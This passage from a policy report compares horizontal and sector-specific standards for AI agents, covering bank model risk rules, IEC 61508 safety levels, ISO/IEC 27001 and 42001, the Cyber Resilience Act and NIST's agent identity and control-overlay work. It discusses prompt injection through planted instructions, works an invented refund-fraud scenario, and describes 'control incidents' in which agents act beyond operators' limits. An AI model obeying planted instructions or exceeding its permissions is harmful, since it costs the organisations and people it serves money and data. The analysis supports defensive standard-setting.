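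Very little in the framework's main categories is specific to banking. A hospital could use most of them, including permissions, human approval, vendor risk, testing and recovery after a failure. The banking content comes from existing risk categories, such as credit and compliance, because the OCC tells examiners to consider AI within those rather than as a separate category. This weakens the case for giving each sector its own technical standard for agents. Banking supervisors seem to need a common account of how agents fail, which they can use with the lending and money laundering rules they already enforce.

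### The UK and Singapore

British and Singaporean regulators have not made a comparable exclusion. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has model risk principles, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. Their definition of a model allows qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so a system that produces text can qualify. They also cover important rule-based calculations that are not models. But the principles were not written for agents, and a bank in London would have the same trouble validating a vendor's changing model as a bank in New York. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, relies on its existing rules, including those that hold named senior managers responsible for their part of the business.

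The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further in November 2025, when it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions that expressly cover generative AI and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would then apply controls in proportion to those ratings, from development to monitoring. These steps closely resemble those in SR 11-7 but apply to a wider range of systems. Singapore's proposal weakens the claim that agents are too new for a regulator to say anything general about them, though it leaves firms to deal with the technical difficulties of testing them.

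International work may bring the American approach closer to these. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, consulted until July 2026 on sound practices for AI in finance, a project that Bowman started. Meghji describes its main idea as governing each use of AI in proportion to how much it matters, and expects American examiners to be using the final report in 2027. A bank would then have to show which of its uses are minor to get lighter treatment. In Meghji's experience, most banks think they have about five AI systems but usually have closer to fifty.

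## What do general software and functional-safety standards show?

Device rules and bank guidance each developed inside one industry, while other standards began as common rules that industries then adopted, rewrote or ignored. Several sectors based their own versions on IEC 61508, which covers safety equipment. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, still has one certificate for every kind of organisation. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds standards for particular products to a common set of requirements.

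### A common scale for safety equipment

IEC published IEC 61508 between 1998 and 2000. It covers functional safety, meaning safety that depends on an electrical or electronic system working correctly, such as a sensor that closes a valve before a tank bursts. The standard applies in any industry and grades these safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL):

| Level | Function in constant use: dangerous failures per hour | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed |
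|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 10 million | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 100 million | Below 1 in 10,000 |

IEC 61508 does not specify which safety integrity level (SIL) a plant needs. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises too high once every ten years, and the operator will accept a burst once every 5,000 years. The shut-off may then fail in at most 1 of 500 emergencies, which falls in the SIL 2 range.

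IEC 61508 offers a scale of thresholds and lets each user choose one, which avoids Bisconti and Galisai's objection that no single threshold suits every field. A common agent standard could likewise define, for example, four grades of resistance to planted instructions. A hospital and a bank could then require different grades while using the same test.

The SIL figures apply to random hardware failures, such as a sensor wearing out. Software does not wear out, and its faults are present from the start, so IEC 61508 specifies stricter development methods at higher SILs instead of a measured failure rate. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

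### What each sector changed

The process industry, which includes refineries and chemical works, kept most of the common base. Its version, IEC 61511 (2003), uses the same four levels. Companies that make sensors and controllers follow IEC 61508, and companies that assemble them into a plant's safety system follow IEC 61511. Suppliers benefit from a single standard because they sell the same sensor to many kinds of plant.

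The machinery standard IEC 62061 (2005) uses the same scale but omits the top level, SIL 4, because a machine accident rarely calls for more risk reduction than SIL 3 provides. Many machine builders instead use ISO 13849-1, which has its own "performance levels" and descends from an older European standard. A joint project to merge the two ended without producing a combined standard, so builders still have to choose between them.

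Carmakers rewrote much more of IEC 61508, which works best where a separate safety system guards the equipment. A car's brakes and steering are both the equipment and the safety system. Carmakers also produce millions of identical vehicles, and the driver may be able to prevent an accident after a fault. ISO 26262 (2011) therefore has its own safety levels, from A to D, based on how severe the injuries could be (1 to 3), how often the car is in the dangerous situation (1 to 4) and how hard the driver would find it to keep control (1 to 3). Engineers often add the three scores as a shortcut. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

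Steering that locks at motorway speed scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it gets level D. A fault that could cause equally severe injuries in an equally common situation scores 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 and gets level B if almost any driver could handle it. Something similar might work for agents. If a pharmacist approves each dose change, the agent could qualify for a lower level than one that acts alone. However, a driver notices a locked steering wheel at once, whereas a tired pharmacist may approve a wrong dose without reading it.

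The new scale made evidence harder to reuse. There is no official conversion between SIL and the car levels, so chip makers that sell to both factories and carmakers often have the same chip assessed under both standards.

Aviation never adopted the common base, IEC 61508. Its own software standard, DO-178, first appeared in 1982, long before IEC 61508, and the current version is DO-178C (2011). It assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. Like IEC 62304 for medical software, it sets no numerical failure rate. Aviation regulators approve software as part of a whole aircraft, so a general certificate would have been little use to aircraft makers.

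Sectors thus kept the common scale where they bought the same components, and replaced it where people played a different role in preventing accidents. Sectors whose regulators already had their own approval process, such as aviation, had little reason to switch. The process industry published its version three years after the IEC completed the base standard, while machine builders took five years and carmakers eleven. Hospitals and banks most resemble the process industry because they buy the same agents, but even a three-year wait would span several generations of models.

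### How many test hours a low failure rate needs

Suppose a developer wants to show by testing alone that an agent meets the SIL 3 limit, a dangerous failure rate below one in ten million per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, that probability has to be no more than 5%:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

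With λ = 1/10,000,000, *T* is about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years. This is the 3/*n* rule applied to hours instead of cases. If the agent fails once during the test, the required test time rises to about 47 million hours.

The developer can run many copies at once. But if the vendor replaces the model every 60 days, finishing in time would take about 21,000 copies running day and night, and the result would arrive just as the model went out of use. A more realistic test, with 1,000 copies running for two weeks, would show only that the failure rate is below about nine in a million per hour, which barely meets SIL 1.

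Operating hours from an agent's previous version provide limited evidence about a new one. When engineers change conventional software, they can often trace which functions the change affects and keep the old evidence for the rest. But a new language model could change how the agent behaves in any task.

Ordinary use builds up hours much faster. If a million people each run an agent for an hour a day, it reaches 30 million hours in a month. But this means the public does the testing, and many users will not notice or report a dangerous failure. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, but an attacker who finds a planted instruction that works can easily raise the rate by using it thousands of times in a day.

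Safety engineers often avoid the problem by putting a simple protective system around a complicated one. Suppose an agent tries to pay the wrong account less than once per 1,000 hours, and a conventional program that blocks payments to unapproved accounts misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those attempts. If the two fail independently, wrong payments get through less than once in ten million hours. To show each figure with 95% confidence, the developer needs 3,000 failure-free hours for the agent and 30,000 simulated payments for the blocking program, which a computer could run in an afternoon. When the vendor changes the model, the developer has to repeat only the agent's 3,000 hours.

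Nannini and colleagues likewise treat limiting an agent's privileges through controls outside the generative model as a compliance problem specific to agents. These controls work only when a simple rule can identify the dangerous action. A rule can easily block a payment to an unknown account, but it would miss a number misread from a payslip because that number looks like any other.

### A common standard for AI in safety functions

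ISO and IEC are trying to extend functional safety to AI. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The payment blocker is an example of the second, although it protects money instead of people.

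Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, shows that the guidance part covers the same three arrangements. The proposal also describes general material on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety, with the most detail on machine learning.

The work has been slow. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the comment period for a draft of the examples closed in April 2026. The whole series was still in development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's government portal on standards. ISO published a separate specification on AI safety in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024, so the car industry has its own document before the common requirements are ready. The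 order was the opposite with IEC 61508, a base standard that sectors later adapted.

TS 22440 is for developers of safety-related systems, so it will probably not apply to most office agents. It could cover an agent that controls ventilation in an operating theatre, but not one that prepares loan files.

### Does a common security certificate reduce incidents?

Unlike IEC 61508, ISO/IEC 27001, first published in 2005, is a management system standard. An organisation assesses its own security risks, chooses controls and has an outside auditor check the system. *The Role of Employees' Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance* (Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev) reports that more than 70,000 organisations worldwide have held the certificate. Health care, telecoms and energy have supplementary guidance, but organisations in all three sectors can get the same certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 has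 a similar structure for AI, so ISO/IEC 27001's record is relevant to agents.

That record is hard to judge because researchers have rarely measured whether certification itself prevents incidents. Studies of comparable schemes give mixed results. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, modeled how breaches and perceived compliance affect each other, using data from 243 American hospitals. They found that compliance had no effect on actual security in hospitals with mature security operations.

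American hospitals have also had to attest that they met federal standards for electronic health records, which include requirements to protect patient data. Compared with similar hospitals, those that attested to the first stage of the standards had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. Attestation had no apparent connection with malicious breaches by insiders.

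Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed certificate for five basic technical controls, and it applies to organisations of any kind. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* puts the figure at 92%.

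These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the certificate from the kind of organisation that seeks one. In DSIT's survey of 606 current and former certificate holders, most thought they would very likely have put the controls in place anyway. If they are right, the certificate itself did little to lower their claims.

The same evaluation has one of the few direct findings about ISO/IEC 27001. Of 53 organisations certified to that standard but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but an organisation can evidently pass an audit of its management system while lacking protections that a short checklist would have required.

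South Korea has had similar trouble with ISMS-P, a national certificate modelled on ISO/IEC 27001. Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reported that by December 2025, 27 of 263 certified companies had suffered data breaches and none had lost its certificate. This 10% breach rate doesn't show that the certificate failed, because nobody has compared these companies with similar uncertified ones. But breaches at the telecoms company SK Telecom and the online retailer Coupang persuaded the government that some companies were complying only on paper.

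The government announced a reform in April 2026. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, three tiers will replace the uniform standard, with the strictest for companies whose failure would affect the most people, such as telecoms carriers and data centres. Auditors will inspect sites and try to break into systems instead of mainly reading documents. The reform keeps a common framework but varies its strictness by public impact, an alternative to writing a new standard for each industry.

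The broadest evidence concerns individual controls. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of real organisations, 11 of them from industry. Reducing the number of systems exposed to attackers had the strongest link with fewer or less costly incidents, followed by installing security updates quickly. A second login step, such as a code from an app, cut the risk to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%. However, an insurance study of whole organisations tested eleven controls, and this one had the weakest link with fewer claims. Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one, although most of their evidence is correlational.

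The American credit bureau Equifax held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate when attackers stole the data of about 148 million people in 2017. The certificate required Equifax to deal with known weaknesses, but Danylak and colleagues explain that employees had left one unpatched, and that subsidiaries relied on the certificate instead of doing proper security reviews. Similarly, a hospital might have an audited policy that agents get only the access they need, while its office agent can edit every medication list. An auditor would have to log in as the agent to see what it can actually edit.

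Certificates may still be useful as signals. Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind (2025) studied the spread of ISO/IEC 27001 across 128 countries and found signs that organisations use it to reassure business partners, especially where regulation is weaker. Investors do not always seem reassured by certification. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) found that share prices reacted positively to 145 Cyber Essentials awards but negatively to 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications. Neither result shows which certificate prevents more breaches.

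### Common rules with product standards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It came into force in December 2024 and, according to the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software body, applies in full from 11 December 2027. Because the law covers so many products, the European Commission wanted a "two-fold approach", with horizontal standards for the general framework and methods, and vertical standards for particular products.

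A vertical standard in this sense covers a type of product rather than an industry. The standard for routers applies to a router in a hospital, a bank or a home. If Europe wrote a vertical standard for AI agents, it would therefore be horizontal in the sense that it would apply across industries.

ETSI is writing 17 vertical standards for browsers, password managers, routers, smart-home virtual assistants and other products that the Act classifies as important. For most of these products, a maker can assess its own work only if it follows a cited harmonised standard or an equivalent. Otherwise, it has to pay an outside assessor.

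The work has gone quickly. The Commission requested the standards in February 2025, and by August 2026 ETSI had sent its 41 member organisations final drafts of all 17. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act* expected final versions by December 2026. In mid-August, cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide to the law, noted that the Commission had not yet cited any standard under the Act, so none gave a presumption of conformity.

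The vertical standards are faster partly because they are written without waiting for the horizontal ones. Kokx (2025), in *CEN-CLC JTC 13 / WG 9*, lists a deadline of August 2026 for the horizontal standards on processes and October 2026 for the vertical standards. The horizontal standards on products are not due until October 2027, a year after the vertical ones. If the two sets differ, ETSI may have to revise its vertical standards just before the law applies in full.

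None of the product categories is for general AI agents, which do not fit neatly into them. At a March 2026 meeting of W3C, the body that develops web standards, a participant asked whether the browser standard covered "agentic things" (W3C, 2026). ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026) takes its scope from the EU's legal description of a browser as software that lets people access and display web content, so the answer depends on whether an agent fits that description.

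Under the Act, a product's category depends on its core function. A browser with a built-in agent is still a browser, so it would need to meet the browser requirements. An office agent that opens web pages as one of many tasks would probably not count as a browser, even if it contains one, so it would face only the general requirements. A malicious web page could nevertheless hijack either product in the same way.

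Machinery safety standards have three levels. ISO 12100 is the basic type-A standard, type-B standards cover a single matter such as emergency stops, and type-C standards cover one kind of machine, such as industrial robots. If a type-C standard departs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard takes priority for that kind of machine. Type-A and type-B standards still apply to a new kind of machine that has no type-C standard.

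Information technology has no comparable order of priority. In May 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the joint ISO and IEC committee for the field, set up a group under its incoming chair, Laura Lindsay, to make the case for a process like IEC's for identifying committees with a "Horizontal Function". The group's task goes no further than that, so any decision about which committees would qualify is still some way off.

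The obvious candidate for AI is SC 42, the JTC 1 subcommittee that is writing TS 22440 and had 48 standards in development in July 2026. Its scope already includes guidance for other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications, according to Portail Qualité. But those committees don't have to follow this guidance, so one that wrote a standard for hospital agents could use SC 42's terms and tests or invent its own.

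## Is NIST writing common or sector standards for agents?

Like SC 42, NIST can offer common terms and tests for AI agents but cannot make other bodies use them. It is part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes voluntary guidance and supports standards committees. It cannot license, inspect or fine the companies that build agents. Buyers and regulators may still give its guidance force. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, advises financial institutions to take part early, before the resulting standards influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions.

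Almost all of NIST's published work on agents applies to every sector. NIST has consulted particular sectors mainly about what stops them from adopting agents.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched the initiative on 17 February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The work has three pillars:

- *Industry-led standards.* NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, publishes voluntary guidelines and promotes American leadership in international standards bodies.
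- *Open protocols.* NIST tries to remove barriers to protocols that let agents and tools from different companies work together. The National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source versions.
- *Research.* NIST studies how agents can identify themselves, and develops security evaluations that could also help buyers compare products.

In January, NIST had already asked for comments on agent security. Respondents widely agreed that established security principles still apply, and some suggested how to adapt them. SpruceID, an identity software company, compares prompt injection to attempts to fool face recognition systems. Designers of those systems expect attacks and use several layers of protection because no single control is enough. SpruceID wants firm limits on agents' permissions, so that an agent that obeys a planted instruction can do little damage. Kotz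 reports that two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, asked for records that distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. A hospital and a bank would need both the limits and the records for the same reasons.

The sector work started with listening sessions in health care, finance and education, which NIST scheduled from April. The sessions were meant to identify barriers to adoption and "inform concrete projects to spur confident adoption in key sectors". A hospital might report that it cannot connect an agent to an old records system, which could lead to an interface project but not to a limit on wrong doses. Barriers to adoption and safety overlap, though, since a hospital may hold back from using agents because nobody has defined what is safe enough. NIST does not appear to have published findings from the sessions by early December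 2026.

In August, NIST (2026) joined the Genesis Mission, a national AI programme, and assigned its part to its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. This is also sector work, but its stated aim is to accelerate AI innovation.

### How an agent proves who it is

NIST's most developed agent project concerns identity. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed to show how existing login and access standards could work for agents. The project would build example systems from commercial products and describe them in a practice guide. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

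An agent that logs in to another system has to establish who it is, for whom it acts and what it may do. Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's office agent to book appointments from referral letters. With the standards that Booth and colleagues list, the process could work like this:

1. The hospital gives the agent its own cryptographic identity, for example through a framework called SPIFFE. The agent holds a secret key and proves its identity by signing messages with it, without revealing the key.
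2. The nurse signs in through OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, and approves the task.
3. The hospital's authorisation server issues a token, which is a signed digital pass, under a standard called OAuth 2.0. The token names the nurse and the agent, lists the permitted actions and expires after ten minutes.
4. The agent presents the token to the records system, perhaps through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. The system checks the token and records that this agent acted for this nurse.

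An OAuth extension can also require the agent to prove that it holds the matching key, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it.

The permitted actions should be those on which three lists agree:

permitted actions = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Here *U* is what the nurse may do, *A* is what the hospital lets this agent do, and *T* is what the task needs. The nurse may read letters, book appointments and edit medication lists. The agent may read letters, book appointments and send messages. The task needs only reading and booking, so the token allows only those. The agent cannot edit a medication list for this nurse, even though the nurse can. If it hands the booking to a second agent, that agent should receive only permission to book.

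Many organisations use much cruder methods. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on the public comments, describes users who share their own passwords with agents, which leaves the records system unable to tell the nurse from the agent. Others give agents permanent keys that work for anyone who finds them, and leave those keys in configuration files and logs. The post also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, because users who are asked constantly learn to click "allow" without reading. One remedy under development is to have the user approve a whole plan of action at once.

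Better login standards would not solve every problem. *T* is the hardest list to write because an agent chooses its steps as it works. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set minimum permissions for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions. They also ask what happens when an agent combines data from several sources. For example, it could use appointment times and a staff list to tell a receptionist which patients are seeing a cancer specialist. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for identity specialists, concludes that current frameworks can handle simple agents but that delegated authority and access control at scale remain open problems.

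### Why identity suits a common standard

A login standard is useful only if both sides follow it. A private agent that pays a hospital bill has to deal with both the hospital and the bank in one task. If each sector designed its own login, the developer would have to build two, and the bank might not be able to read the hospital's proof of who had authorised the payment. Checking that a key belongs to a particular agent requires no knowledge of medicine or banking.

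Sectors may still need different settings. NIST names financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas where an organisation particularly needs proof of who acted. A bank might want tokens to expire sooner, and a hospital might need to keep its logs for longer. The OpenID Foundation has already written an OAuth profile for financial services, FAPI, and the health standards body HL7 publishes one for access to patient records, SMART App Launch. Identity may therefore be the easiest part of agent safety to organise in layers, since the common standard and some sector profiles already exist.

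Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners similarly recommends giving every agent a separate identity and narrow permissions.

Booth and colleagues, however, start NIST's project with agents inside organisations, where someone can control both the agent and the systems it uses, rather than with the private inbox. They exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, and may take up public-facing and individual agents later. This is a sensible place to begin, because a company has little control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell one from a human customer. But it leaves out most of the people whom no sector regulator covers, and they have the most to gain from a common standard.

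*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. The practice guide has not yet been published.

### How an overlay adapts the common catalogue

NIST's other major project for agents builds on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, and other organisations may choose to. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology, setting or purpose. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the plan for AI overlays in August 2025.

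The plan covers five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. DHInsights gives workplace assistants and coding assistants as examples of single agents. The multi-agent overlay covers agents that work together on longer tasks. Each overlay covers a type of technology or activity across industries, so the single-agent overlay would apply to the office agent at both the hospital and the bank.

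In a January outline, NIST (2026) explained how it builds an overlay. It first matches known attacks on AI with controls in the catalogue. It then identifies the controls an organisation should already have and adapts the relevant ones to AI. NIST can reword a control, recommend a value for a blank that the catalogue leaves open, or add an explanation. For the control on least privilege, which limits access to what a task requires, NIST explains that an organisation should set minimum access rights for services, models and data pipelines as well as users.

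The outline shows eleven sample controls for predictive AI. NIST planned to add explanation to all of them, recommend a value for one and reword none. If the agent overlays are similar, they will mostly contain advice on applying existing controls to agents. That would fit the respondents' view that established principles still hold, although the controls may need more changes for agents than for predictive systems because agents act on other systems.

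A hypothetical set of layers for the office agent shows where a sector could add its own requirements:

| Layer | Author | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | NIST | Allow only the access that a task requires |
| Agent overlay | NIST | Count every tool the agent can call as access, and check again when the tools change |
| Health overlay | A health agency or association | Allow no change to a medication list without a pharmacist's approval |
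| Local settings | The hospital | Let this agent read letters and book appointments |

A sector is free to write the third layer. NIST's *Control Overlay Repository* accepts overlays from governments, companies, universities and non-profits. Sharing an overlay is voluntary, and so is using one, unless a regulator or customer requires it.

The current design would suit some hospital agents poorly. NIST assumes that every AI system in the series has a "moderate" security impact, a federal category that excludes loss of life and life-threatening injury. An agent that can change insulin doses does not fit that category. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption, and a health overlay could start from the stricter "high" set of controls. The overlays also protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they would work more reliably against an intruder who alters a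 dose than against an authorised agent that enters the wrong one.

Agents come last in the publication order. NIST intended to release drafts of the overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still contained only the January outline. The new title follows an executive order of 29 September requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The five planned uses stayed the same.

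In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI that focuses on agents and includes a new index of those attacks, with comments due by 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) describes the draft's purpose as providing a common language for other standards and guides. Since NIST builds its overlays by matching attacks to controls, a better list of attacks on agents should make the agent overlays easier to write. It would also let a hospital's supplier and a bank's supplier report the same attack under the same name.

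No list of attacks will stay complete for long. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports securing AI through continuous monitoring and updates. An overlay that relied on a single test before release would fit badly with that advice in any sector.

### The AI Risk Management Framework and its profiles

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, before most companies had agents. It is a voluntary guide for any organisation, with advice grouped under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, counts 72 items. The first is to understand, manage and document the legal requirements that apply to an organisation's AI. A bank and a hospital can both do that, but their documents would be very different.

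The framework does not set a tolerable level of risk, which it treats as dependent on context. Profiles can make the framework more specific. A cross-sector profile, such as NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, covers a technology or activity found in many industries. A use-case profile covers one setting, and the framework mentions hiring and fair housing as possible examples.

The closest NIST has come to a sector profile is one for critical infrastructure. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated in September 2026, lists a concept note for it. But the US government counts sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, including health care and financial services. A profile that covers hospitals and banks cannot include much guidance on medication lists or loan files unless NIST divides it further. NIST does not appear to have published a profile of the framework for agents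 in a single regulated field.

NIST also has profiles of its separate Cybersecurity Framework. The National Law Review describes one of these, the Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft from December 2025 that covers the security risks and opportunities AI brings to organisations in general. A sector could build on either framework, but a hospital given separate profiles for AI risk and cybersecurity, plus an overlay for agents, might not know which to read first.

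### Common practices for incidents

In October 2026, NIST turned to agents that act outside their instructions, the kind of failure that Anthropic had disclosed in its security tests. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. The practices include strict limits on network access, a way to shut an agent down quickly, and drills for the staff who would do so.

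The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without anyone's instruction and that breaks the operator's limits or security measures. It can happen outside computer security, for example when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery. An action that results from prompt injection is not primarily a control incident, because the attacker instructed it. The distinction helps engineers find the cause, but a patient whose record goes to a stranger suffers the same harm whether or not an attacker instructed the agent. A hospital that recorded only control incidents would therefore miss many of the failures it needs to track.

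NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set their own severity scores, and they leave a common scoring method to future work. Until that method exists, a hospital may rate a lost referral as minor while a bank rates a misdirected $500 payment as serious, and nobody could usefully combine their reports. The common method will be difficult to write because it has to compare money with injury, and that comparison is partly a value judgement.

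Responsibility for responding to incidents is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting with more than 400 participants. It lists further work on how organisations share incident information and on what model developers, deployers and users should each do after an incident. NIST also intends to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents.

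### Who should set the limits?

NIST's work in 2026 shows a clear division between technical controls and sector adoption:

| Work in 2026 | Scope | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Request for comments on agent security | All sectors | Threats and controls |
| Identity concept paper and posts | Mainly organisations, in any sector | Login, delegation and permissions |
| Listening sessions | Health care, finance and education | Barriers to adoption |
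| Genesis Mission work | Manufacturing and critical infrastructure | Faster innovation |
| Agent overlays, planned | All sectors | Security controls |
| Incident practices | Developers and testers of highly capable agents, possibly deployers | Prevention and response |
| Draft classification of attacks | All sectors | Common terms |

None of this work sets a maximum rate of wrong doses, unauthorised payments or successful prompt injections. NIST also has no graded scale for agents comparable to the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, so a regulator that wanted a limit would have to choose the number and work out how to measure it.

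There is a good case for leaving numerical limits to sector agencies. The tolerable error rate depends on the use, and a technical institute has no special authority to choose it. The FDA, unlike NIST, already has the injury reports and legal powers needed to enforce a limit. NIST also depends on companies to share what they know about their agents' weaknesses, and they might share less if they expected NIST to use the information to set limits on their products.

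This division works only if the sector agencies set limits for agents. At present, the hospital's office agent mostly falls outside device rules, US bank model risk guidance excludes agents, and the private inbox has no sector agency. If NIST leaves limits to agencies that don't set them, the companies that build and install agents will choose their own.

NIST could reduce this problem without deciding how much harm is tolerable. It could publish a graded scale for resistance to planted instructions, along with results from its own security evaluations. A hospital could then require a certain grade in its purchase contracts without waiting for a regulator, and individuals could at least compare products before giving one their email password.

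## What can ISO/IEC 42001 certification say about an agent?

If companies choose their own limits for agents, their customers need a way to check that they chose carefully. One option is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI published in December 2023. An outside auditor examines how an organisation manages its AI, and a hospital, a bank and an online shop can all earn the same certificate. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the organisation has considered an agent's risks and made someone responsible for them, but weak evidence that the agent itself is safe.

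### How the standard works

Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025) outlines the requirements. In practice, an organisation works through these steps:

1. *Scope.* It decides which activities and AI systems to cover, and identifies the laws and expectations that apply to them.
2. *Risk assessment.* It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then lists and rates the risks.
3. *Impact assessment.* It considers how each system could affect individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on this step.
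4. *Choice of controls.* It chooses measures to reduce the risks and compares them with a reference list in Annex A, which covers subjects such as data quality, event logs and suppliers. CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* counts 38 controls under nine objectives. The organisation can leave some out, but has to justify its choices in a "statement of applicability".
5. *Internal audit.* It checks whether staff follow the system, and senior managers review the results.
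6. *Correction.* When something falls short of the requirements, it fixes the problem, looks for the cause and checks that the fix worked.

Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and issues refunds. The clauses would apply roughly as follows:

| Clause | What the shop might do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Include the agent in the scope and note the consumer law on refunds | Where the scope ends |
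| 5. Leadership | Put the head of customer service in charge of the agent | Who may switch it off |
| 6. Planning | Assess the risk of instructions planted in a complaint, and the effect on a customer wrongly refused | How much loss and error to accept |
| 7. Support | Train the staff who review refunds | How many reviewers it needs |
| 8. Operation | Cap the refunds and reassess the risks when the model changes significantly | The size of the cap, and which changes are significant |
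| 9. Evaluation | Count wrong refunds and audit its own procedures | The target and the sample size |
| 10. Improvement | Find out why a fraud succeeded and close the gap | How quickly to act |

Several Annex A controls would add requirements for the shop, such as deciding when the agent keeps event logs and dividing responsibilities with the model's supplier.

Very little of the standard is about agents in particular. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies only one relevant passage, which lists "degree of autonomy" as a factor to consider. The shop should therefore examine an agent that pays refunds more closely than one that drafts replies for staff, but it may still let the agent pay refunds without human approval.

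### Two shops with the same certificate

The standard sets no maximum for an agent's permissions, its error rate or the time before a person steps in. An invented attack shows how much this can matter. If someone finds a planted instruction that works every time, the shop's greatest loss is:

refund cap × refunds per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent

Shop A caps each refund at $50, and its staff respond to unusual activity within ten minutes. Shop B caps each refund at $2,000 and checks for unusual activity once a day. An attacker who obtains one refund a minute could take $500 from Shop A and $2.88 million from Shop B before anyone intervenes.

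Both shops could be certified. An auditor could object if Shop B's own risk criteria ruled out losses above $100,000, because its controls would allow larger ones. But if its managers had knowingly accepted the larger risk and recorded their reasons, the standard contains no figure that the auditor could cite against them.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) similarly criticizes ISO/IEC 42001 and other governance documents for leaving open where a system should check an approval threshold, how it should block an unsafe tool call, and what evidence someone would need to replay a disputed action.

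Supporters can reply that this openness lets one standard serve every sector. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026), explains that the standard avoids specific guidance on management processes, so organisations can combine established frameworks with their own experience. A shop might need a cap on refunds and a hospital a limit on wrong doses, so the same limits would not suit both. Sector limits can also enter through the first step, when an organisation has to identify the legal requirements that apply to it.

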